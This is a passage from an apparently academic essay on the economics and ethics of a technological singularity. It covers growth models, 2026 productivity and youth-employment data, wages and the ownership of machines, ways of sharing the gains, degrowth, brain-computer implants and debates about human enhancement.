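The slow version is closer to an explosion than it appears. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, 0.95 implies that growth eventually climbs to 19 percent, though this takes a very long time. A value of 0.90 would imply 9 percent, and at 1 growth would never settle at a finite rate. The inputs aren't known well enough to tell these cases apart. One input, the set of tasks that firms had automated in each year, comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

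Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's own results suggest that the disagreement is about how fast automation will proceed. They agree that growth can explode once machines do everything, but they estimate the speed of automation from a past in which no machine could do most intellectual work. The slow version of their model is the wrong one to use if AI breaks with that past, and the fast version is wrong if care work, construction and negotiation resist automation for decades.

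The table compares the growth figures. Each depends on the assumption beside it.

| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Elasticity of 1.25, machines 10 percent more productive each year | Growth takes off after about 70 years |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software research fully automated, other sectors 5 percent | Singularity within six years |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Data and capital both accumulate | Infinite output at an unspecified date |
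| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Elasticity of 0.3, machines improve as in business generally | 2.5 percent growth in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Elasticity of 0.3, machines improve as in computing | Nearly 10 percent by 2040, infinite around 2060 |

### Energy, materials and regulation

None of these results can hold all the way to infinity, because production uses energy and matter. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when such limits rule out runaway growth. A cap on a facility's power, cooling or data bandwidth limits how fast its AI can improve. Reinvesting profits gets around this limit only if returns to capital increase, so that doubling the capital more than doubles what it adds.

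The mathematics is sound, but a ceiling matters only if the economy is near it. Nordhaus doubts that energy is a fundamental barrier, because the energy needed per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. The energy needed for steel, cement and transport has not fallen nearly as much. If output grew 30 percent a year and used electricity in proportion, the world would have to double its generating capacity every 2.6 years. Growth that fast would require either building capacity at an unprecedented rate or a large and continuing fall in the energy used per unit of output.

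Regulation could delay growth, because governments decide where companies may build power lines, which drugs may go on sale and whether a machine may practise medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the strength of the regulatory response one of the main open questions. A country that allowed much faster automation might pull ahead of its rivals, which would give them a reason to loosen their own rules, though they might not do so.

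### What the 2026 figures show

American productivity growth looks healthy but not explosive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary widely, though, and the bureau revises them heavily. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported a first estimate of 3.6 percent for the same quarter. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947.

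That is much closer to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's slow version than to the 4.2 percent at which their fast version starts. Manufacturing is even further from a take-off. Its productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year and has risen by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, so the factories that would have to make ever more machines are barely becoming more efficient.

Labour's share of output in the same release was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's supply-side route predicts a decline in this share. In his simulation, however, growth passes 20 percent only when capital's share is above about 80 percent. Capital's share is now 47.3 percent, and at the pace he extrapolates, just under half a percentage point a year, it would take another 70 years to reach that level. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profit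 margins.

Investment has changed the most. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that, or more than 2 percent of American GDP, in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match, so spending this much shows that the firms expect a large productivity boom. The spending is good evidence of what the companies expect, but those expectations could be wrong. Railway and telecoms investors also spent heavily, and although they were partly right about the technology, they were wrong about the profits.

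Suppliers also limit how quickly money can be turned into computing power. A data centre needs a grid connection, transformers, cooling equipment and advanced chips, and the makers of some of these take years to expand. Explosive growth driven by machines would almost certainly show up in energy figures, but the Stanford indicators show only a slight rise in the growth of electricity generation, and growth in total energy use remains around its historical average.

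### How fast AI and ordinary growth can coexist

AI can advance very quickly for years before GDP responds much, partly because it is used in only a small share of work hours. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from *The Economist* in March 2026, reports that generative AI's share of American work hours was 5.7 percent in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. If AI raised output by a quarter during those hours, the result would be a one-time gain of 1.4 percent in total output. Spread over a few years, that would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. AI use has grown since then, but a firm that buys a better model still has to reorganise its work around it before the gains are large.

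GDP also measures a result by what people pay for it, which can differ greatly from its difficulty or importance. Even if each one took $1,000 of computing, the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October would add less than $400,000 to an economy of more than $30 trillion. They may eventually be worth far more, but only after someone builds a product on them.

Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion later. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, growth looks the same for 75 years whether people keep some tasks forever or growth eventually becomes infinite. Nordhaus's simulated economy also looks unremarkable for decades. But ordinary growth does count against the claim that an explosion has already begun, and each further year of it makes the fastest forecasts harder to defend.

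The supply chain for machines would provide a more informative sign. The Stanford team traces a dollar spent on electronics back through every supplier to measure how much of it pays for capital and how much for labour. If the whole dollar went to capital, machines would be making machines with no human work at any stage, which is the loop that explosive growth requires. In July 2026, capital's share was flat or falling slightly.

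## Wages, ownership and the purpose of work

Singularitarians usually describe the economic result of an intelligence explosion as abundance, meaning that machines produce so much, so cheaply, that nobody needs to be poor. This claim concerns distribution as well as output, because an economy can grow enormously while most people gain little.

### The promise of abundance

Kurzweil expects falling prices to spread the wealth. In his account, a new technology is expensive and works badly at first, so only the rich buy it. By the time it works well it is cheap, and eventually it is almost free, as happened with mobile phones. He expects energy, food and medicine to follow once they depend mainly on information technology. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, makes a similar case in *Abundance* (2012), written with the journalist Steven Kotler. They cite aluminium,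 a luxury metal until chemists learned to extract it cheaply with electricity in the 1880s. They conclude that people often run short of a resource because they lack the technology to reach it, not because there is too little of it.

Heads of AI companies have extended the argument to labour. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI would make goods cheaper because labour is a large part of their cost at every stage of production. WISE's *Finding Meaning in the Age of AI* reports that Elon Musk, in a 2023 conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, predicted "a point when no job is needed", after which people would work only for personal satisfaction.

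Altman warned that, despite falling prices, most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies, because income would move from workers to owners. Kurzweil puts more trust in markets. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, cites Kurzweil's view that an open free-market system gives the best chance of AI serving human interests.

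### What happens to wages

Cheap goods help people only if they have an income, and most people's income comes from wages. In the production formula with equal weights on machines and labour, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = ½(Y/L)^(1/σ)

Here Y is output, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In the earlier example, labour stays at 1 while machines rise from 1 to 100. If these are amounts per person, output per person starts at 1 and the wage at 0.5, whatever the elasticity. The table shows their values when machines reach 100.

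| Elasticity | Output per person | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

At an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, yet the wage rises from 0.5 to 2.75, five and a half times its starting level. A falling labour share therefore doesn't by itself mean that workers are getting poorer. Output is highest when machines replace people most easily, but wages peak at a lower elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 2 triples output and cuts the wage by almost half.

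The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. At an elasticity of 2, that is 27.5 per person. If everyone owned an equal share, each person would have 30.25 in all. If a tenth of the population owned all the machines, each owner would have about 278 and everyone else 2.75. Owners' income would rise from 11 times that of non-owners to 101 times. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from ownership.

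### Machines that fully replace a worker

Musk describes the case in the last row of the table. If a machine can do everything a worker does, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. If the machine costs $5 an hour, a person can earn at most $5 an hour for the same work, and this limit falls as machines get cheaper. However, some customers may pay extra for a human nurse or musician, and a shortage of chips could keep machines expensive for a while. Some singularitarians also expect people to stay employable by enhancing themselves.

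Wages can fall outright if production also needs something scarce. Suppose that land, buildings and other ordinary capital are fixed and earn a third of all income, and that machines raise the total work done tenfold. Output then rises to 4.6 times its earlier level, but pay for an hour's work falls by 54 percent because each hour is combined with less land and ordinary capital. Landowners' income also rises to 4.6 times its earlier level, even if they own no machines.

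That result assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If they are imperfect substitutes, wages in the same example rise as long as the elasticity of substitution is below 3. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds a similar threshold in a fuller model. It is well above standard estimates of the elasticity, so AI raises wages in the main version. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of what workers do, which makes them a reasonable guide to the next few years but a poor one to a world with superintelligence.

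Falling prices could still make up for lower pay. If a household spends half its income on housing and food, and the price of everything else falls by 90 percent, its old standard of living costs 55 percent of what it did. The household can then lose up to 45 percent of its income without becoming poorer. But if its pay drops from $30 an hour to $5, cheaper software and gadgets won't make up the difference.

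Bostrom answers that in an astronomically large economy, even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo objects that if growth happens mostly in computing while food still needs land and energy, the owners of machines can outbid everyone else for both. A tiny share of total income would then buy only a tiny share of the food. Pueyo points to recent famines in which demand for biofuels helped raise food prices. Bostrom's answer works only if machines also make the essentials abundant, or if governments protect people's access to them.

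Evidence on prices is limited so far. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms from February to April 2026. Firms expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, the early gains will go mainly to owners and remaining staff, not customers. Competition may push prices down later, as it did for computers.

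### Young workers in 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing people concerns workers at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

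The gap in young workers' employment comes mainly from companies hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Young workers' employment has also declined in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Employment of experienced workers has grown in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

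Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the earlier version of the study, which reported a 16 percent decline, and concluded that the pattern was probably not an early effect of AI. In the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to some rival explanations, noting, for example, that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps.

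French data look similar. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate and that junior hiring for office work has fallen 28 percent.

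The evidence for an AI effect is weaker in Canada. Employment there grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 in jobs at all levels of likely exposure to AI, though more slowly for younger workers. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused the fall in youth hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, published by the French Treasury (DG Trésor) in June 2026, calls the net effect on jobs still uncertain, because AI replaces some labour while higher productivity can raise demand for other labour.

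The studies make it plausible that AI is reducing junior hiring in some office jobs. That wouldn't show that a singularity is approaching, since ordinary automation has often closed off one kind of entry-level job while total employment grew. The studies can't rule out a singularity either, because the American and French ones compare workers more exposed to AI with those less exposed, and would find no gap if machines replaced both groups equally. Full replacement would instead show up as falling employment or pay at every age, and a labour share falling much faster than it has so far.

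### Ways of sharing the gains

The most familiar proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $12,500 a year would cost about $3.4 trillion, or roughly a tenth of GDP. That is a heavy burden today, but the same payments would take a much smaller share of an economy many times larger. The more serious objection is that people whose labour nobody needs would lose the power that comes from being able to strike and from paying taxes the government needs. They would depend on the continuing goodwill of voters, officials and the owners of machines. Landlords might also capture part of the payment through higher rents where housing is scarce.

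The money could come from taxes on capital. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent tax on income from machines, shared equally, would give each person 2.75, doubling the income of those who own nothing. Critics object that owners would build fewer machines or move them abroad, which would lower wages. Wages would fall, but perhaps not by enough to leave people without machines worse off. Even if the tax halved the number of machines, an extreme reaction, the wage would fall to about 2.0 and the payment to 1.4. A person without machines would then have 3.4, compared with 2.75 without the tax. If machines fully replace workers, extra machines don't raise wages, so the objection is much weaker. Owners could still move their machines abroad, and countries with no AI industry would have little to tax.

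Wide ownership would give people a claim on profits instead of a benefit that a government can cut. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Altman proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year to a fund for all adult citizens, alongside a tax on land. A public fund that kept every share would own about 22 percent of those companies after ten years, which would give politicians great influence over business. Giving shares directly to individuals would avoid this, but people in need would sell them, and ownership could become concentrated again within a generation.

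Shorter hours would share out the remaining work. At an elasticity of 2, a worker could earn as much as before in less than a fifth of the hours. Hours in rich countries have already been falling for two centuries. But shorter hours don't help people who have no job, and they fail when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because the wage then stays at 0.5 and anyone who halves their hours also halves their pay.

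### AI shares as insurance

People could also try to protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this strategy. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline and says so in a preface.

In the model, a singularity has a small chance of happening each year. In the main case, it raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Dividends from AI companies rise from 15 percent of the old total to 32 percent of the new one, making them 3.2 times as large. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, as fire insurance does.

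Investors will pay extra for AI shares as insurance against a singularity. If there were no chance of one, AI shares and other shares would trade at similar prices relative to their dividends. With a chance of 1 percent a year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. The premium shrinks if a singularity might cause human extinction, because the insurance only benefits investors who survive.

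The protection is only partial because households can't buy the most valuable claims. Founders and early investors hold many of them, and some are claims on companies that don't exist yet. The model also fixes the size of the household's loss in advance, so it can explain why AI shares might be expensive but not how many a family should buy. Many families could buy few or none. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the country's shares, so the people who depend most on wages have the least insurance.

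Chen then considers government transfers, allowing for waste that rises with the tax rate. Suppose a singularity multiplies total consumption by ten and leaves the household with a twentieth of its former share, so the household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27 percent of the proceeds wasted, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its level before the singularity. In the milder main case, the same tax would turn the 25 percent loss into a gain of about 5 percent. These figures assume that the tax doesn't slow growth and that the government can collect it from the AI owners despite the power their technology gives them.

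The paper also argues that uninsured households might rationally block AI development that would benefit society. In its example, a household refuses a singularity that has a 70 percent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 percent chance of cutting it by a quarter. However, Chen warns in the preface that the proof is wrong unless extinction risk is left out. The example also assumes far more risk aversion than the share-price calculations do. With their lower risk aversion and no extinction risk, the household would accept.

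### What companies are for without paid work

A secure income would not replace everything people get from work. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, Danaher (2017) distinguishes between how to distribute the gains from automation and what people would do with their lives. The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf take up the second question and ask what it means for companies. In a summary from Carnegie Mellon University (2019), one of them cites his own father, who had no money problems but missed the community, dignity and stimulation of work.

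Kim and Scheller-Wolf argue that a meaningful activity has to engage a person and also be worth doing, for instance because it helps others. Raising children or caring for relatives can meet both conditions without pay. But they think that for many people a job is the best available opportunity for meaningful activity, and even a generous basic income would not replace that opportunity.

Mass unemployment caused by automation creates a problem for the main theories of what a company is for. If a company's purpose is to make money for shareholders, it has no reason to care what happens to people it no longer employs. Stakeholder theory seems more promising because it holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the business, but one early definition limits stakeholders to groups whose support the company needs to survive, and a company run by machines doesn't need its former workers.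 Kim and Scheller-Wolf suggest that firms set up communities in which people without jobs could contribute to shared projects, with small shareholdings for the most productive members. It is hard to see how this differs from badly paid work, and it would leave companies in charge of another part of people's lives.

Another reply is to widen the definition of a stakeholder. In the essay collection *Technology, Megatrends and Work* (D'Cruz, Du and colleagues, 2022), Hannah Trittin-Ulbrich and Kirsten Martin return to the idea that a stakeholder is anyone who affects a company or is affected by it, with or without a formal relationship. They also reject the assumption that efficiency for shareholders is a firm's only goal. Displaced workers clearly count under this definition. However, it doesn't determine how much weight their interests should have, and if a technology changes the whole economy,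 everyone is a stakeholder.

Glen Whelan, in the same collection, thinks the largest technology companies may be helping to create a world in which few people work. Some people would lose their sense of who they are, while others would gain time for relationships and activities they had chosen freely. During the transition, society might divide sharply between the workers it still needed and everyone else. Whelan argues that if paid work eventually disappeared, business and business ethics would be of little more than historical interest. That goes too far, because companies without employees would still own resources, sell products and influence governments, and people would still have reason to ask what those companies owed them.

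Society could instead keep jobs for people by refusing to use the machines. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that this would defeat its own purpose. They distinguish four ways in which work supports self-esteem:

- It lets people provide for themselves and their families.
- It brings status and recognition.
- It uses abilities that a person is unusually well suited to exercise.
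- It serves some larger good, as medicine serves health.

Workers would have less reason for pride if they knew that a machine could do their job better and that only a government policy kept it away. A doctor, for example, could hardly feel useful if her patients would recover faster without her. Halting AI development would avoid the comparison with machines, but Cordasco and Véliz think that rival countries would not agree to it and that the lost benefits would be too great. They recommend finding self-esteem in play and the pursuit of excellence alongside machines.

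Chess supports their recommendation, because people still devote their lives to the game and take pride in playing well, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But chess never had to be useful, and someone who became a nurse to help people can't get the same satisfaction from a game. A person who has spent thirty years learning a trade may not be able to replace what it meant to them.

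### The case against growth

Most of these proposals assume that growth is good as long as people share the proceeds. Pueyo disagrees and argues for degrowth, a planned reduction in the economy's use of energy and materials, along with more sharing and democratic control. He makes his case through a thought experiment in which superintelligent machines do exactly what their companies want and governments leave markets alone.

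Companies in this world compete to grow, and they grow by reinvesting what they have left after paying wages, dividends, taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Those that pay out less grow faster and displace the others. Competition therefore pushes wages towards subsistence or zero, as many people fear, but it also pushes down dividends. A company with no human owners to pay would outgrow one that had them. Firms would produce mainly for one another, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone. More efficient use of resources wouldn't protect the environment either, because companies would use the savings to expand.

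If Pueyo is right, wide ownership offers no lasting protection, because competition would eliminate the owners too. He sees this as a reason for hope, since the rich would share everyone else's interest in preventing it. He proposes changing what makes companies succeed. For example, governments and customers could favour firms that score well on a "common good balance sheet", which rates how they treat people and the environment.

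The weakest step in Pueyo's thought experiment is the disappearance of the owners. Shareholders appoint directors and can demand dividends, and companies that never paid anyone would struggle to attract investors. Pueyo's conclusion requires that machines run companies and that no law or shareholder can overrule them, and he builds the experiment by removing such constraints. He acknowledges that the uncertainty is vast. The experiment does show that efficiency and growth are not good in themselves, since an economy could have plenty of both without any people.

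Degrowth would leave less to redistribute, and poor countries still need far more energy, housing and medicine than they have. In Chen's model, by contrast, even wasteful transfers can make households much richer because the economy has grown so much. Pueyo answers that such growth would also give companies the power to refuse the transfers, so governments would have to bring markets under democratic control before superintelligence arrived.

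## Merging with machines and enhancing human beings

A basic income or a public fund could keep people comfortable while machines did the work, but people would still depend on minds they could not understand or overrule. Some singularitarians want to avoid this dependence by making people as capable as the machines. That would take human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires.

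### The fear of being left behind

In *The Merge*, Altman guesses that humanity will either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should be on one team. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people may need to merge with machines to keep collective control of the world.

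In January 2026, Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains with computers, raised $252 million from investors. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), many in Silicon Valley expect AI so advanced that people will be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents the technology as a way for anyone to interact with AI, so the intended customers include healthy people.

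Altman uses the word "merge" loosely. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones and social media influence so much of what people do, and he says it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. But befriending a chatbot would not enable a person to compete with a superintelligence, so only a merger that improves people's own abilities would address his concern.

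Kurzweil's view depends on this stronger kind of merger. He holds that civilisation after the singularity will still be human, and he expects AI to become "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor, but neither would be true if people stayed as they are. Yudkowsky's version of singularitarianism depends much less on merging, because a superintelligence that cared about people could look after them without connecting their brains to machines.

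### Living until the technology is ready

Kurzweil's route begins with life extension, because people have to survive until the later steps are possible. His goal is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he claims that people who look after their health already get back about four months a year, and that this will reach twelve months by the mid-2030s.

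A gain of four months a year is hard to reconcile with mortality figures. American life expectancy at 65 has risen by about two years since 2000, or roughly one month a year. World life expectancy at birth did rise by about four months a year between 2000 and 2019, but largely because fewer children died and more people received treatment for HIV, neither of which slows ageing.

Nautilus highlights Kurzweil's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive. If ageing stopped and the risk of dying stayed at 0.1 percent a year, roughly that of a young adult, about 37 percent of people would live another thousand years (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). But nobody has stopped human ageing, and the longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

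Controlled trials in people offer only modest evidence that ageing can be slowed. In the CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy adults took part for two years, and those in the diet group cut their calories by about 12 percent. Their pace of ageing slowed by 2 to 3 percent on one blood-based measure, while two others showed no significant change. A trial of a much better treatment in people over 80 could show lower death rates within a few years, but evidence that ageing had stopped would take decades. Kurzweil's record of predictions about ageing is poor. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty.

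### What brain implants can do

In the next step, robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. Nobody has tried this in a person. The closest existing technology is the implanted brain-computer interface. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain, usually in areas that control movement, and software translates signals from attempted movements into words or cursor motion.

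Few people have brain-computer implants. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that counted 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 and another that used broader criteria and counted 214. Numbers have grown since. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. It announced then that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains experimental.

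In March 2026, China approved the first implant for sale. The device, NEO, helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects using an air-powered glove. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all 32 trial patients. The university's hospital led the trial.

The most detailed record of daily brain–computer interface use comes from one man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed him for nearly two years. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest software decoded more than 99 percent of words correctly. In ordinary use, he rated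 53 percent of sentences as fully correct, fixed another 13 percent himself and called 26 percent mostly correct.

The table compares performance with that of people who aren't paralysed. Bits per second measure how quickly and accurately someone selects targets on a screen. The Neuralink figure comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the speech record and conversational speed come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

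| Task | With an implant | Without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, words a minute | 56 at home; record of 78 with a 1,024-word vocabulary | About 160 |
| Cursor control, bits per second | 2.9 (Card and colleagues); about 10 (Neuralink) | 8 to 10 with a mouse |

These results are a huge gain for people who could barely communicate. At their best, though, they match what a healthy person can do with a hand and fall well short of what one can do with a voice. They also involve only output from the brain. When Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, plays chess, he chooses the moves and the implant helps him carry them out. It doesn't make him a stronger player, even though *The Merge*, Vance's profile of him, describes AI "fused right into his brain".

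Sending information into the brain is harder still. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical stimulation through implants over two to ten years. The pulses produced sensations of touch, which is far from adding memories or reasoning. The scale is also much smaller than Kurzweil envisions, since the man with ALS has 256 electrodes in a cortex of about 16 billion neurons.

Healthy people would need much stronger evidence that implants are safe. In BrainGate, a long-running American trial, 14 participants had 68 device-related problems over a combined 12,203 days, or about two per person per year. About half were skin irritation, and six were serious. Implants can also stop working. Xing and colleagues mention a Dutch patient who, for more than three years, could start a conversation only by using her implant. Her control of it became unreliable after about seven years,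 though nobody found a technical fault. Someone who kept part of their memory or judgement in a device could lose even more if it failed.

### The case for enhancement

Even if the technology worked, people would have to decide whether to use it. Supporters of enhancement begin with what society already accepts. Vaccines give healthy people immunity they would otherwise lack, and schools teach abilities that nobody acquires unaided. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, notes that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw, and that biomedical scientists increasingly treat ageing as a disease. If doctors may treat cancer, heart disease and dementia separately, it is hard to say why they shouldn't treat ageing, which makes all three more likely.

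This continuity removes the objection that enhancement is unnatural, but it doesn't show that more enhancement is always better. A series of small, similar changes can still go too far, as when a room is warmed one degree at a time until it is too hot.

Supporters also appeal to freedom over one's own body. If adults may risk death climbing mountains, they have a strong claim to be allowed to risk an implant. The claim is weaker when one person's choice puts pressure on others, as it may at work. The physicist J. D. Bernal suggested in 1929 that humanity might split into people who stayed human and people who moved beyond it. Even if both groups chose freely, those who stayed human would face from enhanced people the threat that Altman fears from machines.

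Human enhancement could have large benefits, including longer lives with more time for projects and relationships. The philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that people might eventually reach the limit of what human minds can understand about the universe, and that their descendants would be grateful for a way past it. Samuel Scheffler argues that mortality is part of what makes a human life valuable, and that people should embrace it. Niko Kolodny asks in reply why anyone should prefer a human life to an eternal one, if they can't have both.

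Some critics suspect that the wish to go beyond human limits comes from contempt for human beings. Blackford answers that a person can be dissatisfied with disease or violent aggression without hating humanity. He also draws on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argues that people can judge some parts of human nature good and others bad, and that changing the bad parts is acceptable if it doesn't endanger the good ones.

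### Designed children and unchosen gifts

Freedom over one's own body doesn't cover what parents do to their children. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), objects to parents selecting their children's genes for particular talents. Children can argue with their parents about their upbringing and later reject it, but they can't reject the genes their parents chose. Habermas fears that designed people couldn't see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, or as the equals of those who designed them. He accepts genetic treatment for serious disease, because doctors can reasonably presume that the future person would consent.

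Critics reply that children whose parents leave their genes to chance don't choose them either. Upbringing can also be irreversible, as when a child learns a first language. And some enhancements, such as better memory or resistance to infection, would help with almost any life the child later chose. Habermas still has a good case against parents who design a child for one career, but a weaker one against those who enhance general abilities.

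His objection does not at first apply to adults who choose to merge, because they consent. A different form of it could apply if a company kept the power to change an implant's software. The user would have agreed to the device, but not to every later change in how part of their mind worked.

Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), is more worried about the attitude behind enhancement than about consent. He thinks people should see their talents partly as gifts, and that the drive to master every trait makes this harder. Parents would find it harder to accept children as they come. Successful people would feel they owed nothing to luck, and so feel less obliged to help those who had done badly. Sandel compares this obligation to insurance, in which people share risks partly because they don't know who will fall ill.

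Sandel's strongest argument is about solidarity, but it depends on facts that could turn out either way. If only the rich could buy talent, they might well look down on everyone else. If a public health service offered enhancement to all, people might regard it as a shared benefit, as many do with vaccination. People can also be grateful for a gift while improving it, as musicians can be thankful for their natural ability after ten thousand hours of practice. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores natural functions, but some natural functions, including ageing, harm the people who have them.

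### Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, accepts enhancement but thinks people can have too much of it. In the definitions Blackford quotes, moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", while radical enhancement improves them to levels that greatly exceed this. Genetic modification that made someone as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate. Radical enhancement would take people far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Calment's lifespan.

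The line between radical and lesser enhancements is blurred, but that matters little for the singularity. Blackford concedes that people could argue about whether a drug that helped someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, against Bolt's record of 9.58, was a radical enhancement, though nobody could argue about a person who ran as fast as a cheetah. Kurzweil predicts intelligence a million times greater by 2045, which would clearly be radical.

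Agar bases his objection to radical enhancement on the difference between valuing an ability for its results and valuing its exercise. A car covers 42 kilometres much faster than a marathon runner, but spectators admire the runner, whose limits resemble their own. He argues that people likewise value friendships, careers and works of art from the standpoint of beings with human capacities, so radical enhancement could destroy their reasons for caring about these things. For example, a mother whose mind ran a million times faster than her son's might find it hard to stay interested in his conversation.

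An enhanced person would probably be glad of the change, just as a convert to a cult is usually glad to have joined. Agar thinks this gladness proves little, because the enhancement would also have altered the values by which the person judged it.

Blackford agrees that radical enhancement would change people's standards, and that this makes the choice unusually difficult. But he thinks that people have no real alternative to deciding by the values they have now, and that those values already include some openness to change. People choose to have children, for instance, even though they expect their priorities to shift. He admits that this doesn't fully settle a choice this unprecedented, and sees some reason to proceed gradually.

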